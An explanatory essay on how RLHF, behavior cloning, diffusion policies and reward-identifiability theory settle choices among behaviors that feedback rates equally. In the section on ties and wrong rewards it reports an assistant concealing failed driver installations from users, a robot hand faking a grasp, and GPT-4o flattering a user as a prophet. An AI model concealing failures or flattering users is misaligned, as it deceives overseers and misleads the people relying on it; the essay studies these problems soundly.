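# How learners choose among behaviors that human feedback rates as equally good

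## What does it mean for many behaviors to satisfy an overseer equally well?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. People compare samples of what a system does, and a training program adjusts the system to produce more of what they preferred. Much of the early work used video games and simulated robots. AI companies now use RLHF to turn language models, which by themselves only continue a text, into assistants that answer questions. The method suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognize but hard to define. For example, a person can pick the better of two backflips without a formula for a backflip.

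The overseer is the person or process that supplies the judgments. The policy is the trained system, seen as a rule that gives each possible behavior a probability in each situation. An overseer's judgments seldom single out one behavior. Many different jokes will satisfy someone who asked for a joke, and a robot can carry a cup to a table along many paths. Behaviors that the feedback rates as equally good form a tie. The finished policy usually still favors some of them, and the tie-breaker is whatever in the training process makes one tied behavior more likely than another. Ties also arise in theory, where one reward function can have several optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of how to infer goals from behavior, handles this by assuming that the agent has some fixed way of breaking ties.

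### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they have it write two responses to each of a set of prompts. The responses differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A rater marks the better one, and the developers use these comparisons to train a second model to score responses. Finally, they train the language model to earn high scores. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final step.

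The same procedure works for movement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The overseer could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or decline to compare them. Each answer typically took three to five seconds, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A learner may need thousands of hours of practice, and the feedback covered less than 1% of what the learner did.

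A reward model fills in the rest. This is a model trained on human judgments to predict a score for any behavior, including behaviors that no one has judged. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If behaviors A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

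If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that the rater chooses A is 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same chance, since only the difference counts. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give exactly 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. If that probability was 0.73 for A, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B.

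The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a restraint this often ends badly: language models drift into nonsensical text that happens to score well, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note in their survey of the method. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The training program maximizes

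average reward − beta × D(policy ‖ reference policy),

where beta sets the strength of the penalty and D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, the definition is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

Suppose the reference policy, asked for a joke, tells joke A half the time and joke B half the time, and training moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. It would be zero if the policy had not moved, and ln 2, or about 0.693, if the policy told only joke A. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the strict sense. With beta at 0.1, the penalty for moving to 90/10 is 0.037 units of reward,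 and if both jokes have the same score, no gain in score offsets it.

### How common ties are, and what happens to them in the data

The best counts of ties come from public websites where users compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three such datasets, with 106,000, 30,000 and 24,000 votes. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each were ties. In a sample of 3,000 votes, ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, presumably because both models get those right. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that on Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites, ties were more frequent between more evenly matched models (a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and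 margin), with a median tie rate of 21.1% among the near-even pairs. The two results are hard to reconcile, but in both, ties make up a substantial share of the votes. Because the votes compare finished models, they are only a rough guide to how often raters see no difference during training.

Training data often conceals ties. Lambert describes a five-point rating scale with "tie" in the middle and an eight-point scale with no neutral option. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) write in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that most preference datasets for language models force a choice, and they model a rater who must choose between tied responses as flipping a coin. Meta discarded pairs of similar responses at one stage of training Llama 3, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Christiano and colleagues kept ties, recording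 "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, and *RENEW* (2026) does the same with a label of 0.5.

How a tie is recorded affects what the reward model can learn from it. Giving each behavior half a vote is evidence that their scores should be equal, and Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not too common. Forcing a choice records a winner picked by chance, and discarding the pair removes the evidence of a tie. Even the half vote doesn't indicate which of the two behaviors the policy should adopt.

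### Three kinds of tie

Some ties are harmless. If an overseer has seen two jokes in full and finds them equally funny, and no amount of further thought would change that, either joke will do. But a policy produces thousands of responses, and people can care about the mix even when they have no preference between individual responses. Someone who enjoys both jokes may still object to an assistant that only tells the first. Casper and colleagues give gender balance as an example of a preference that applies to the whole distribution of outputs.

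In other ties, the behaviors are the same during training and differ later. In the standard example, an agent in a game learns to fetch a coin that always lies in the same place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts that when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, fetching the coin and running to its usual place had required the same movements and earned the same reward. The overseer did prefer one goal to the other, but training gave no occasion to express that preference. A proxy goal is one, like running to the usual place, that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but calls for different behavior elsewhere. A distinguishing situation is one in which the two goals call for different behavior. Extra ratings help only if some of them concern distinguishing situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization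 via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method for such cases, but it has to assume that designers can train in distinguishing situations once they have found them, and that the reward there favors the true goal.

Other ties exist only because the overseer cannot see the difference. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes an assistant that runs commands to install graphics drivers and can hide error messages from the user. An overseer who sees no error message does not know whether the assistant left the system untouched or botched the installation and hid the error. Suppose, with invented values, that an untouched system is worth 0 and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6. An overseer who sees no error and thinks it 90% likely that nothing happened will estimate the value at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Both behaviors receive this estimate,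 although hiding a failed installation is much worse than leaving the system untouched. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a similar case from a real training run, in which a robot hand placed between the camera and an object only appeared to grasp it.

### Ties and wrong rewards

A tie differs from a wrong reward, where the feedback rates the bad behavior higher. In the driver example, the untouched system and the hidden failure tie, but the hidden failure (−0.6) scores higher than the visible one (−5). A learner that maximizes this feedback therefore has a reason to conceal its failures, however it breaks ties. Lang and colleagues prove that when raters judge from partial observations of this kind, a policy that is optimal by their feedback but not by the true reward will make its performance look better than it is, sacrifice true reward to make a good impression, or both.

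Careful raters can produce a wrong reward too. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator comparing two actions. The first is always worth 1 to the evaluator. The second is worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it 0. The second action has the higher average rating, 4 against 1, yet it loses 60% of the comparisons. A well-known real case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert attributes such behavior to preference data, which can give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

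Optimizing harder for a wrong reward pushes the policy further toward the bad behavior, because that behavior earns more reward. When behaviors tie, the feedback doesn't favor any of them, and the outcome may change with details of training that have nothing to do with the overseer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes "goal misspecification", where the stated goal is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one, from "goal misgeneralisation", where the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training, as in the coin example.

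### Where a tie can break

People may rate two behaviors as equal while the fitted reward model scores them differently, and the policy learns from the scores. Liu and colleagues give an example from ten reward models that other researchers had fitted to the same Anthropic dataset. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine; one response asks what kind of running the user has in mind, and the other asks what kind of program. The gap between the two scores averaged only 0.0027 across the ten models, but its standard deviation was 0.22, so some models scored the first response higher and others the second. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, likewise reports that standard Bradley-Terry reward models often score the two items in a tied pair quite differently.

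*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that a slight difference in score can shift a great deal of probability when the pull toward the reference policy is weak. If joke A scores 0.22 higher than joke B, moving from 50/50 to 90/10 raises the average reward by 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.088. With beta at 0.1, the penalty for this move is only 0.037, so the policy ends up telling joke A nine times out of ten even though the overseer liked both jokes equally.

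The policy and its training can also break a tie, even when the rewards are exactly equal. The reference policy already makes some behaviors more likely than others, and RLHF both starts from this policy and penalizes departures from it. Casper and colleagues point out that its patterns of behavior can therefore persist through training. Inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, can also break a tie. It is the natural candidate to explain why the agent in the coin game learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

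The remaining candidate is exploration, which is how a learner comes to try some behaviors during training and not others. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy based on what the policy produces. If joke B never comes up, no score can directly reinforce it, however much the overseer would have enjoyed it. Exploration is hard to separate from the other two candidates because the reference policy determines what the learner tries at first, and the reward model soon influences what it tries later. Casper and colleagues describe the resulting loop in systems that keep collecting feedback as they learn: features that the reward model underrates gradually vanish from the samples people see, and once the policy has stopped producing alternatives, further feedback can do little to correct the error.

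## What do robots do when several movements complete the task?

A robot arm needs six joints to put its gripper at a chosen point and angle, but many modern arms have seven or more. A seventh joint lets the elbow swing while the gripper stays still, much as a person can move an elbow with the palm flat on a table. Engineers call such an arm redundant. It can reach a typical target in infinitely many postures, and if the task concerns only the gripper, they all complete it equally well.

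### A tie-breaker written into the controller

For redundant arms, engineers break the tie openly, in the formula that moves the joints. Let q̇ be the list of joint speeds and ν the desired velocity of the gripper. The Jacobian J is the matrix that converts one into the other, so ν = Jq̇. With more joints than the task needs, this equation has infinitely many solutions. The tutorial *Manipulator Differential Kinematics* (2022) gives the standard rule for picking one:

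q̇ = J⁺ν + (I − J⁺J) q̇_null.

Here J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J and I is the identity matrix. Many combinations of joint speeds would produce the desired gripper motion, and the first term is the one with the smallest sum of squares. The second term takes any extra joint motion the engineer wants, q̇_null, and removes the part that would move the gripper. The remainder is in the null space of J, the set of joint motions that leave the gripper where it is.

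Suppose a gripper rides on two sliders stacked on the same rail, so that its speed is the sum of theirs. To move it at 10 cm/s, the first term runs both sliders at 5 cm/s, which gives a sum of squared speeds of 50. Running one slider at 10 and the other at 0 would give 100. If the first slider is near the end of its track and the engineer asks for an extra 4 cm/s from it, the second term changes this request from (4, 0) to (2, −2). The sliders then run at 7 and 3 cm/s, and the gripper still moves at 10.

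Minimizing joint speed determines each small step but not the arm's final posture. With that rule alone, according to *Higher-Order Kinematic Derivatives for Aspect-Preserving Real-Time Numerical Inverse Kinematics* (2026), the final posture depends on the computation's starting guess and not on any criterion, so the result is not repeatable. Engineers therefore usually add a secondary objective, such as staying near a standard posture or maximizing manipulability, √det(JJᵀ), which falls to zero in postures where the gripper cannot move in some direction. *CRISP* (2025), a set of controllers for robots that run learned policies, offers a spring-like pull toward a resting posture. A person chose each of these tie-breakers, and anyone can find them in the code.

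### When a policy averages its demonstrations

Learned policies contain no line of code for choosing among movements that complete the task. In behavior cloning, a policy learns to reproduce the actions of a demonstrator, often a person operating the robot by remote control. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and half the demonstrations steer around it at −30 degrees and half at +30. The simplest policy outputs a single angle, and training minimizes the average squared difference between this angle and the demonstrated ones. An output of −30 matches half the demonstrations exactly and misses the rest by 60 degrees, for an average squared error of 1,800. An output of 0 misses every demonstration by 30 degrees, for an average of 900. The policy therefore steers straight ahead and hits the obstacle.

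More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because their mean would still be 0. If 60% of them went left, the mean would be −6 degrees, which would probably still end in a collision. Using absolute instead of squared error does not rule out a collision either, because with an even split, every angle from −30 to +30 degrees has the same average error of 30 degrees.

Redundant arms have the same problem when they learn from examples. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) that the average of two postures that both reach a target may not reach it. Designers can avoid this by keeping only demonstrations of one posture, but the robot then lacks an alternative when an obstacle or a joint limit rules that posture out. Averaging can also occur in reinforcement learning. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional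 Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent started midway between symmetric goals and was rewarded for reaching any of them. A Gaussian policy, which outputs one preferred action plus random variation around it, averaged the opposite directions and hardly moved.

### How Diffusion Policy commits to one route

The best-known remedy is *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which adapts a method already used to generate images. During training, a program adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the camera images. When the robot runs, it starts from pure noise and subtracts the noise the network predicts, over many small steps, until a usable sequence of actions remains.

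The network still trains on squared error, but averaging does much less harm here because a noisy action partly indicates which route it came from. Suppose the noisy angle in the obstacle example is +10 degrees. If the noise has a standard deviation of 30 degrees, there is a 66% chance that the original angle was +30 rather than −30, and the best estimate of the original is 0.66 × 30 − 0.34 × 30 = 9.6 degrees. If the standard deviation is only 10 degrees, the chance is 99.8% and the best estimate is 29.9 degrees. As the noise shrinks from step to step, the estimate moves away from the middle and settles on one side. The random draw at the start largely determines which side, so a new draw can send the robot the other way.

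The robot must also stay on its route. A policy that chose afresh at every step could go left, then right, then left again. Diffusion Policy plans a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it plans again. Carrying out eight steps worked best on most tasks. In the Push-T test, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go around the block on either side. Chi and colleagues found that their policy used both sides equally often and kept to one side within each attempt. Two older methods favored one side, and a third failed to commit to either. On a physical version of the task, Diffusion Policy succeeded 95% of the time and the best older method 20%. Across 15 tasks, the average improvement was 46.9%.

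### Does the ability to keep several routes explain the success?

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models, with plain regression on 28 benchmarks. Unlike earlier researchers, they gave both methods the same modern network designs. The flow models did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, all of which demanded high precision.

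They then looked directly for separate routes. At the point in Push-T where going left or right works equally well, the sampled trajectories all went to the same side. Next, they drew 64 actions for each situation and had the robot carry out the average, which should sharply reduce success if the samples are split between two routes. Success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task.

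In a third test, they retrained both methods on Tool-Hang demonstrations from a policy with no randomness, which always responded to the same situation in the same way. The flow model still scored higher, 0.72 to 0.64, but the gap was smaller than with the original human demonstrations, where the scores were 0.78 and 0.58. The older explanation may therefore account for more of the gap than the paper's summary suggests, although the new demonstrations may also have been easier to imitate for other reasons.

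Pan and colleagues instead credit the flow model's advantage over regression to computing the action in several steps, with a training signal for each step and some noise during training. They built a two-step policy that has these features but uses no randomness when it runs. On LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated household tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, against 81.6% for the flow model and 78.0% for regression.

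Regression steers into the obstacle less often than one might expect because, with camera images or many joint readings as input, two demonstrations almost never start from the same observation. If one demonstrator went left with the block slightly to one side, and another went right with the block a little further over, a policy can fit both by switching sharply between them. In a simulated kitchen where people had done the chores in various orders, regression produced about as many different orders as the flow model. In such cases, an incidental detail of what the robot observes decides which movement it makes. When the researchers built data with two actions for exactly the same state, regression did choose an action in between.

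Datres and colleagues likewise found few situations with several demonstrated answers in the standard simulation benchmarks. They also identify a limit on diffusion and flow policies where real alternatives exist. Such a policy is in effect a function from random noise to actions, and a smooth function that produces both −30 and +30 degrees must also produce the angles between. Suppose the noise is one number from a standard normal distribution and the angle changes by at most 100 degrees per unit of noise. Crossing the 60-degree gap then takes at least 0.6 units. If the crossing is centered on zero, about 24% of attempts land between the two routes. A function ten times as steep reduces this to about 2%.

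Other work from 2026 suggests that Diffusion Policy may not reliably keep every demonstrated route. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that trained policies often concentrate on one option per observation, and attributes this to how researchers construct the training data. The loss matters when a later program samples many candidate actions from the policy and picks the best. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) also found that the plain method suppressed some options, and changed how training pairs noise with actions to restore them. On simulated tasks with two options, success stayed at 96.67% on a block-stacking task and fell slightly on another, from 100% to 97.78%. On a physical robot with two hands, the new method used each hand equally often, but success fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on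 another. Keeping both options may therefore reduce reliability somewhat.

### Movements that people judge

When an overseer only compares video clips, the robot has to find an acceptable movement itself, whereas a demonstrator would show it one. In the classic case, from Christiano and colleagues, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour to make, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. A reward function that OpenAI staff spent two hours writing by hand also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one.

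The form of the reward model limits which preferences it can learn. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 human judgments to train Hopper to do double backflips, with a reward model that takes earlier moments into account. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed. Single and double flips pass through much the same positions, so such a model cannot count the rotations.

Video can also hide differences. When the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, the developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. The standard versions of these simulated tasks penalize large torques (strong turning forces at the joints). Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. This brought the reward closer to what people judge, but it also removed a tie-breaker much like the minimum-speed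 rule for redundant arms. Two gaits that look alike on video can now tie even if one strains the motors far more.

Robots can walk or run at a given speed in many ways. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, normally earns reward for moving forward, and Christiano and colleagues used 800 comparisons to teach it to do so on one leg. A reward for speed alone doesn't distinguish that gait from an ordinary run at the same speed. Suppose the reward is speed in meters per second minus 0.1 times effort. An upright run at 3.0 with an effort of 2 earns 2.8, and so does a lopsided gallop at 3.1 with an effort of 3. Anyone watching would prefer the upright run, but the reward rates the two equally. Training may settle on whichever gait it finds and improves first, and that can change with the seed alone, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

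Designers who care how a movement looks can add a motion prior, which gives extra reward for moving in a certain style. In *AMP* (2021), the designer supplies recordings of the desired style. A second network learns to tell these recordings from the policy's own movements, and the policy earns a style reward when its movements resemble the recordings. If the upright run in the example earns 0.9 for style and the gallop 0.2, the totals are 3.7 and 3.0, so the two gaits no longer tie. Whoever selects the recordings and sets the weight of the style reward now chooses the gait.

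### When the scene predicts the instruction

Ties between movements are usually easy to see, as when a robot can go left or right. They are harder to see when a robot could be responding to either of two cues and would move the same way. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. If each training scene comes with only one task, a policy will produce the same actions whether it follows the instruction or just does what robots always do in that scene. Researchers call reliance on an irrelevant cue, such as the scene here, a shortcut.

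Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, created this tie deliberately. They recorded 20 demonstrations of an arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from a left camera, and 20 of it putting a snack bag on the plate, all from a right camera. Both bags were always on the table, so either the instruction or the camera view was enough to identify the correct one. The researchers then fine-tuned π0, a model already trained on large robot datasets, and tested each instruction with the view from the other camera. People watched the videos and scored each attempt 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none. The average score was 0.6, and the arm completed the instructed task only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, reduced the shortcut score to 0 and raised success to 75%, though each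 condition had only ten attempts.

Their mathematics shows why the third object helps. For two sets of demonstrations that share no tasks and no viewpoints, the statistical dependence between task and viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within each set, measured in bits and added across both sets. With one task and one viewpoint per set, C is 0 and the dependence is 1, so the task can be identified from the camera angle alone. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints per set, in every combination, C is 8 and the dependence falls to 0.33. Sharing a task or a viewpoint between the sets further lowers the maximum possible dependence. Adding viewpoints can hurt, however, if each task has its own. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 in this way in simulation, one model's success on new combinations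 dropped to zero.

The policy could have fit the data using either the camera angle or the instruction, and none of this explains why it learned the camera angle. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn simple patterns first, and that inputs which differ more between datasets influence early training more. In large robot datasets, the images differ more than the instructions do. *APT* (2026) similarly argues that if 99% of the demonstrations in a scene perform the same task, the instruction adds at most 0.08 bits of information about the right action, so a policy that ignores language has almost the same training loss as one that reads it. Training then favors the policy that ignores language, the paper argues, because it is simpler. Both explanations rely on inductive bias, and their support is mostly theoretical.

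The problem also occurs in models that score very well on ordinary tests. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, first with the usual instructions and then with none. They also wrote new instructions for the same kinds of scenes and recorded whether the robot performed the new task or the one from training. The table gives success rates in percent.

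| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: new task done | New instruction: training task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Some of the new tasks involved objects the models had not seen in fine-tuning, so lack of skill explains part of the low success, but not why the robots so often carried out the old task instead. When Fang and colleagues removed the object of the old task from one group of scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. In the part of LIBERO where every task shares the same scene, no model succeeded more than about 10% of the time without an instruction. The image does not show which task to do in that part, so the models needed the instruction during training to tell the tasks apart.

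Robots can also use language as a shortcut. In a test from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), training always paired the word "red" with a downward movement. The word could still trigger that movement after the researchers moved the red object to the top. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that use the instruction to select a familiar trajectory and the camera image only to adjust it. Such a policy may pass a test that changes only the instruction, but fail when someone moves the object.

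## What do human ratings leave undetermined, even with unlimited data?

More demonstrations of the original kind could not have shown whether the robot arm should follow the instruction or the camera angle, because both rules fit all of them. Human ratings have the same limit. If an overseer would answer every possible question the same way under two different reward functions, no number of answers can show which one the overseer has. The reward function is then partially identifiable, meaning unlimited data can narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

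### How a data source groups reward functions

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how large this set is for the common kinds of data. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes the overseer's true reward function and returns the data the overseer would eventually produce. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ fall into the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). With unlimited data a learner can find the right group, but something other than the data has to settle which member it picks. What the designers later compute from the reward, usually a policy, is another function, g. The ambiguity is harmless if

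f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

so that every member of a group leads to the same result.

Comparing two jokes, A and B, reveals only the difference between their scores, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the comparisons as well as scores of 102 and 101. A system that has to tell one of the jokes will choose A in both cases. But if the system may also stay silent, and silence is worth 50, it will stay silent under the lower scores and tell joke A under the higher ones.

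### Potential shaping

When behavior unfolds over time, a reward function gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each move from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. A trajectory is a complete run from a starting state. Its return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every earlier step. Potential shaping changes the rewards of single moves without changing how complete runs compare. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with zero for any state where a run ends. The new reward is

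R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot starts at a dock and can reach a goal either directly or through a hall, with γ at 0.9.

| Move | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dock to hall | 0 | 9 |
| Hall to goal | 10 | 0 |
| Dock to goal | 8 | 8 |

Under Reward 1, the route through the hall has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under Reward 2, it is 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. The direct route has a return of 8 under both, so a rater who compares the two routes prefers the hall with a probability of 0.73 whichever reward is used. Reward 2 is Reward 1 shaped by a potential of 10 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. On the hall route, Reward 1 is given for reaching the goal and Reward 2 for entering the hall, but raters' comparisons of complete runs cannot show which reward is correct.

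A robot trained on Reward 2 gains nothing by going in and out of the hall repeatedly to collect the 9. If the robot can return to the dock, and Reward 1 gives 0 for doing so, Reward 2 gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The round trip then earns 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so shaping never changes which policies are best.

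### What each kind of comparison fixes

Comparing short clips distinguishes Reward 1 from Reward 2. Skalse and colleagues assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with returns as the scores, and that they compare every possible pair of fragments, or pieces of trajectories. These comparisons determine the reward of every possible move, but not the rewards of impossible moves (Theorem 3.8). The proof compares a single move with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the rater prefers the move with probability p, its reward is ln[p / (1 − p)], which is about 1 when p is 0.73. The rater would be indifferent between moving into the hall and the empty fragment under Reward 1, but would prefer the move more than 99.9% of the time under Reward 2.

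No one rates empty clips in practice, so ratings can leave the best route undetermined. Suppose each clip shows one of the robot's three moves. Subtracting 5 from every number under Reward 1 gives −5, 5 and 3, and the differences between clips stay the same. But the route through the hall is now worth −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5 and the direct route is worth 3, so the direct route is now best. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on the length of clips to future work.

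Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine each trajectory's return up to one constant shared by all trajectories (Theorem 3.9). They leave undetermined any potential shaping that uses the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of moves the robot can never reach.

A perfectly consistent rater, who always chooses the option with the higher return, reveals less about the rewards. Doubling all rewards would not change this rater's choices. If the rater compares fragments, Theorem 3.10 shows that the choices never determine the scale of the rewards, and that in some environments they determine only the order of the moves' rewards and which of them are zero. For comparisons of complete trajectories, Theorem 3.11 gives only a lower bound on what remains undetermined.

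| Data | What unlimited data leave open | Always enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible moves | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Rewards of unreachable moves; shaping with equal potential at all starting states | Yes |
| Consistent comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible moves; scale; in some environments, everything except order and zeros | No |
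| Consistent comparisons of full trajectories | At least the rewards of unreachable moves, the same kind of shaping, and scale | No |

Noise in the ratings helps distinguish overseers because the error rate depends on how far apart two outcomes are in value. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 8 and 0 to one overseer and 10, 2 and 0 to another. If both are perfectly consistent, they rank the outcomes identically, and no comparison between these outcomes distinguishes them. If both are noisy, the first prefers the best outcome to the middle one 88% of the time and the second 99.97% of the time. This difference in values matters when a choice involves chance. If the overseers can take either the middle outcome for certain or an even gamble between the best and the worst, the gamble is worth 5 on average to both, so the first should take the certain outcome and the second should gamble.

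Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise. It also depends on seeing each pair many times. If a rater erred one time in ten regardless of how much two behaviors differed in value, the ratings would reveal only the order of the behaviors. Designers could instead ask a consistent rater to compare gambles over behaviors, which recovers the relative sizes of the differences in value (Theorem 3.12).

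### Why most of the ambiguity is harmless in a fixed environment

If comparisons fix all returns up to a constant, they also fix the average return of every policy up to that constant, and so they determine which policies are best. Skalse and colleagues find that many other data sources also determine the best policies, including numerical ratings of whole runs and several kinds of expert demonstrations. A learner can therefore find a policy that the overseer would consider optimal even if infinitely many rewards fit the data.

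If two trajectories are equally good, every reward in the group gives them equal returns, so the result doesn't determine which one the learner chooses.

The guarantee also requires comparisons that cover a wide range of behaviors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons identify differences in reward only for the behaviors they cover. A fitted reward model has to extrapolate to any other behavior.

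The learner also needs the right model of how people choose. In the usual model, a rater compares the total reward in two clips. In an alternative, the rater compares the clips' regret, which is how far each falls short of the best available behavior. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites earlier work in which the regret model identified rewards better. Time preferences can matter too. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that demonstrations from someone with such preferences generally contain too little information to identify the right policy.

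Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in a model of human behavior affect the reward inferred from demonstrations. They set partial identifiability aside by assuming that the correct model would yield a unique reward, and measured the model's error by the KL divergence of the assumed behavior from the real behavior. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but the proof relies on a demonstrator whose behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition with a constant c, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence. Their experiments with simulated and human demonstrators fit this more hopeful result.

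### When the environment changes

Designers often learn a reward in one setting and use it in another, such as learning it in a simulator and using it on a real robot. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small change in dynamics, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, can make a learned reward useless (Theorem 4.2). The theorem applies to data that depend only on the average reward of each action. Demonstrations are the main case, because they show which action an expert chose but not how the expert valued each possible outcome.

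Suppose a robot puts down a cup, which lands upright 90% of the time and tips over 10% of the time. The reward is 10 for an upright cup and −20 for a tipped one, so the action's average reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. Rewards of −86 for upright and 844 for tipped also average 7 and would fit the demonstrations just as well. On an uneven table where the cup tips 20% of the time, the true average falls to 4, but the alternative rewards average 0.8 × (−86) + 0.2 × 844 = 100. Any average L is possible on the new table, with rewards of 14 − L for upright and 9L − 56 for tipped. The old data likewise place no constraint on the new average reward of any other action whose outcome probabilities changed.

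Two of the theorem's assumptions limit how much this should worry designers. First, it allows rewards of any size, and small changes in dynamics need extreme rewards to do harm. If the cup's two values must lie between −20 and 20, the average on the new table can only be between 4 and about 8.4. Second, it assumes that the reward depends on the outcome of an action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action taken, this kind of ambiguity disappears.

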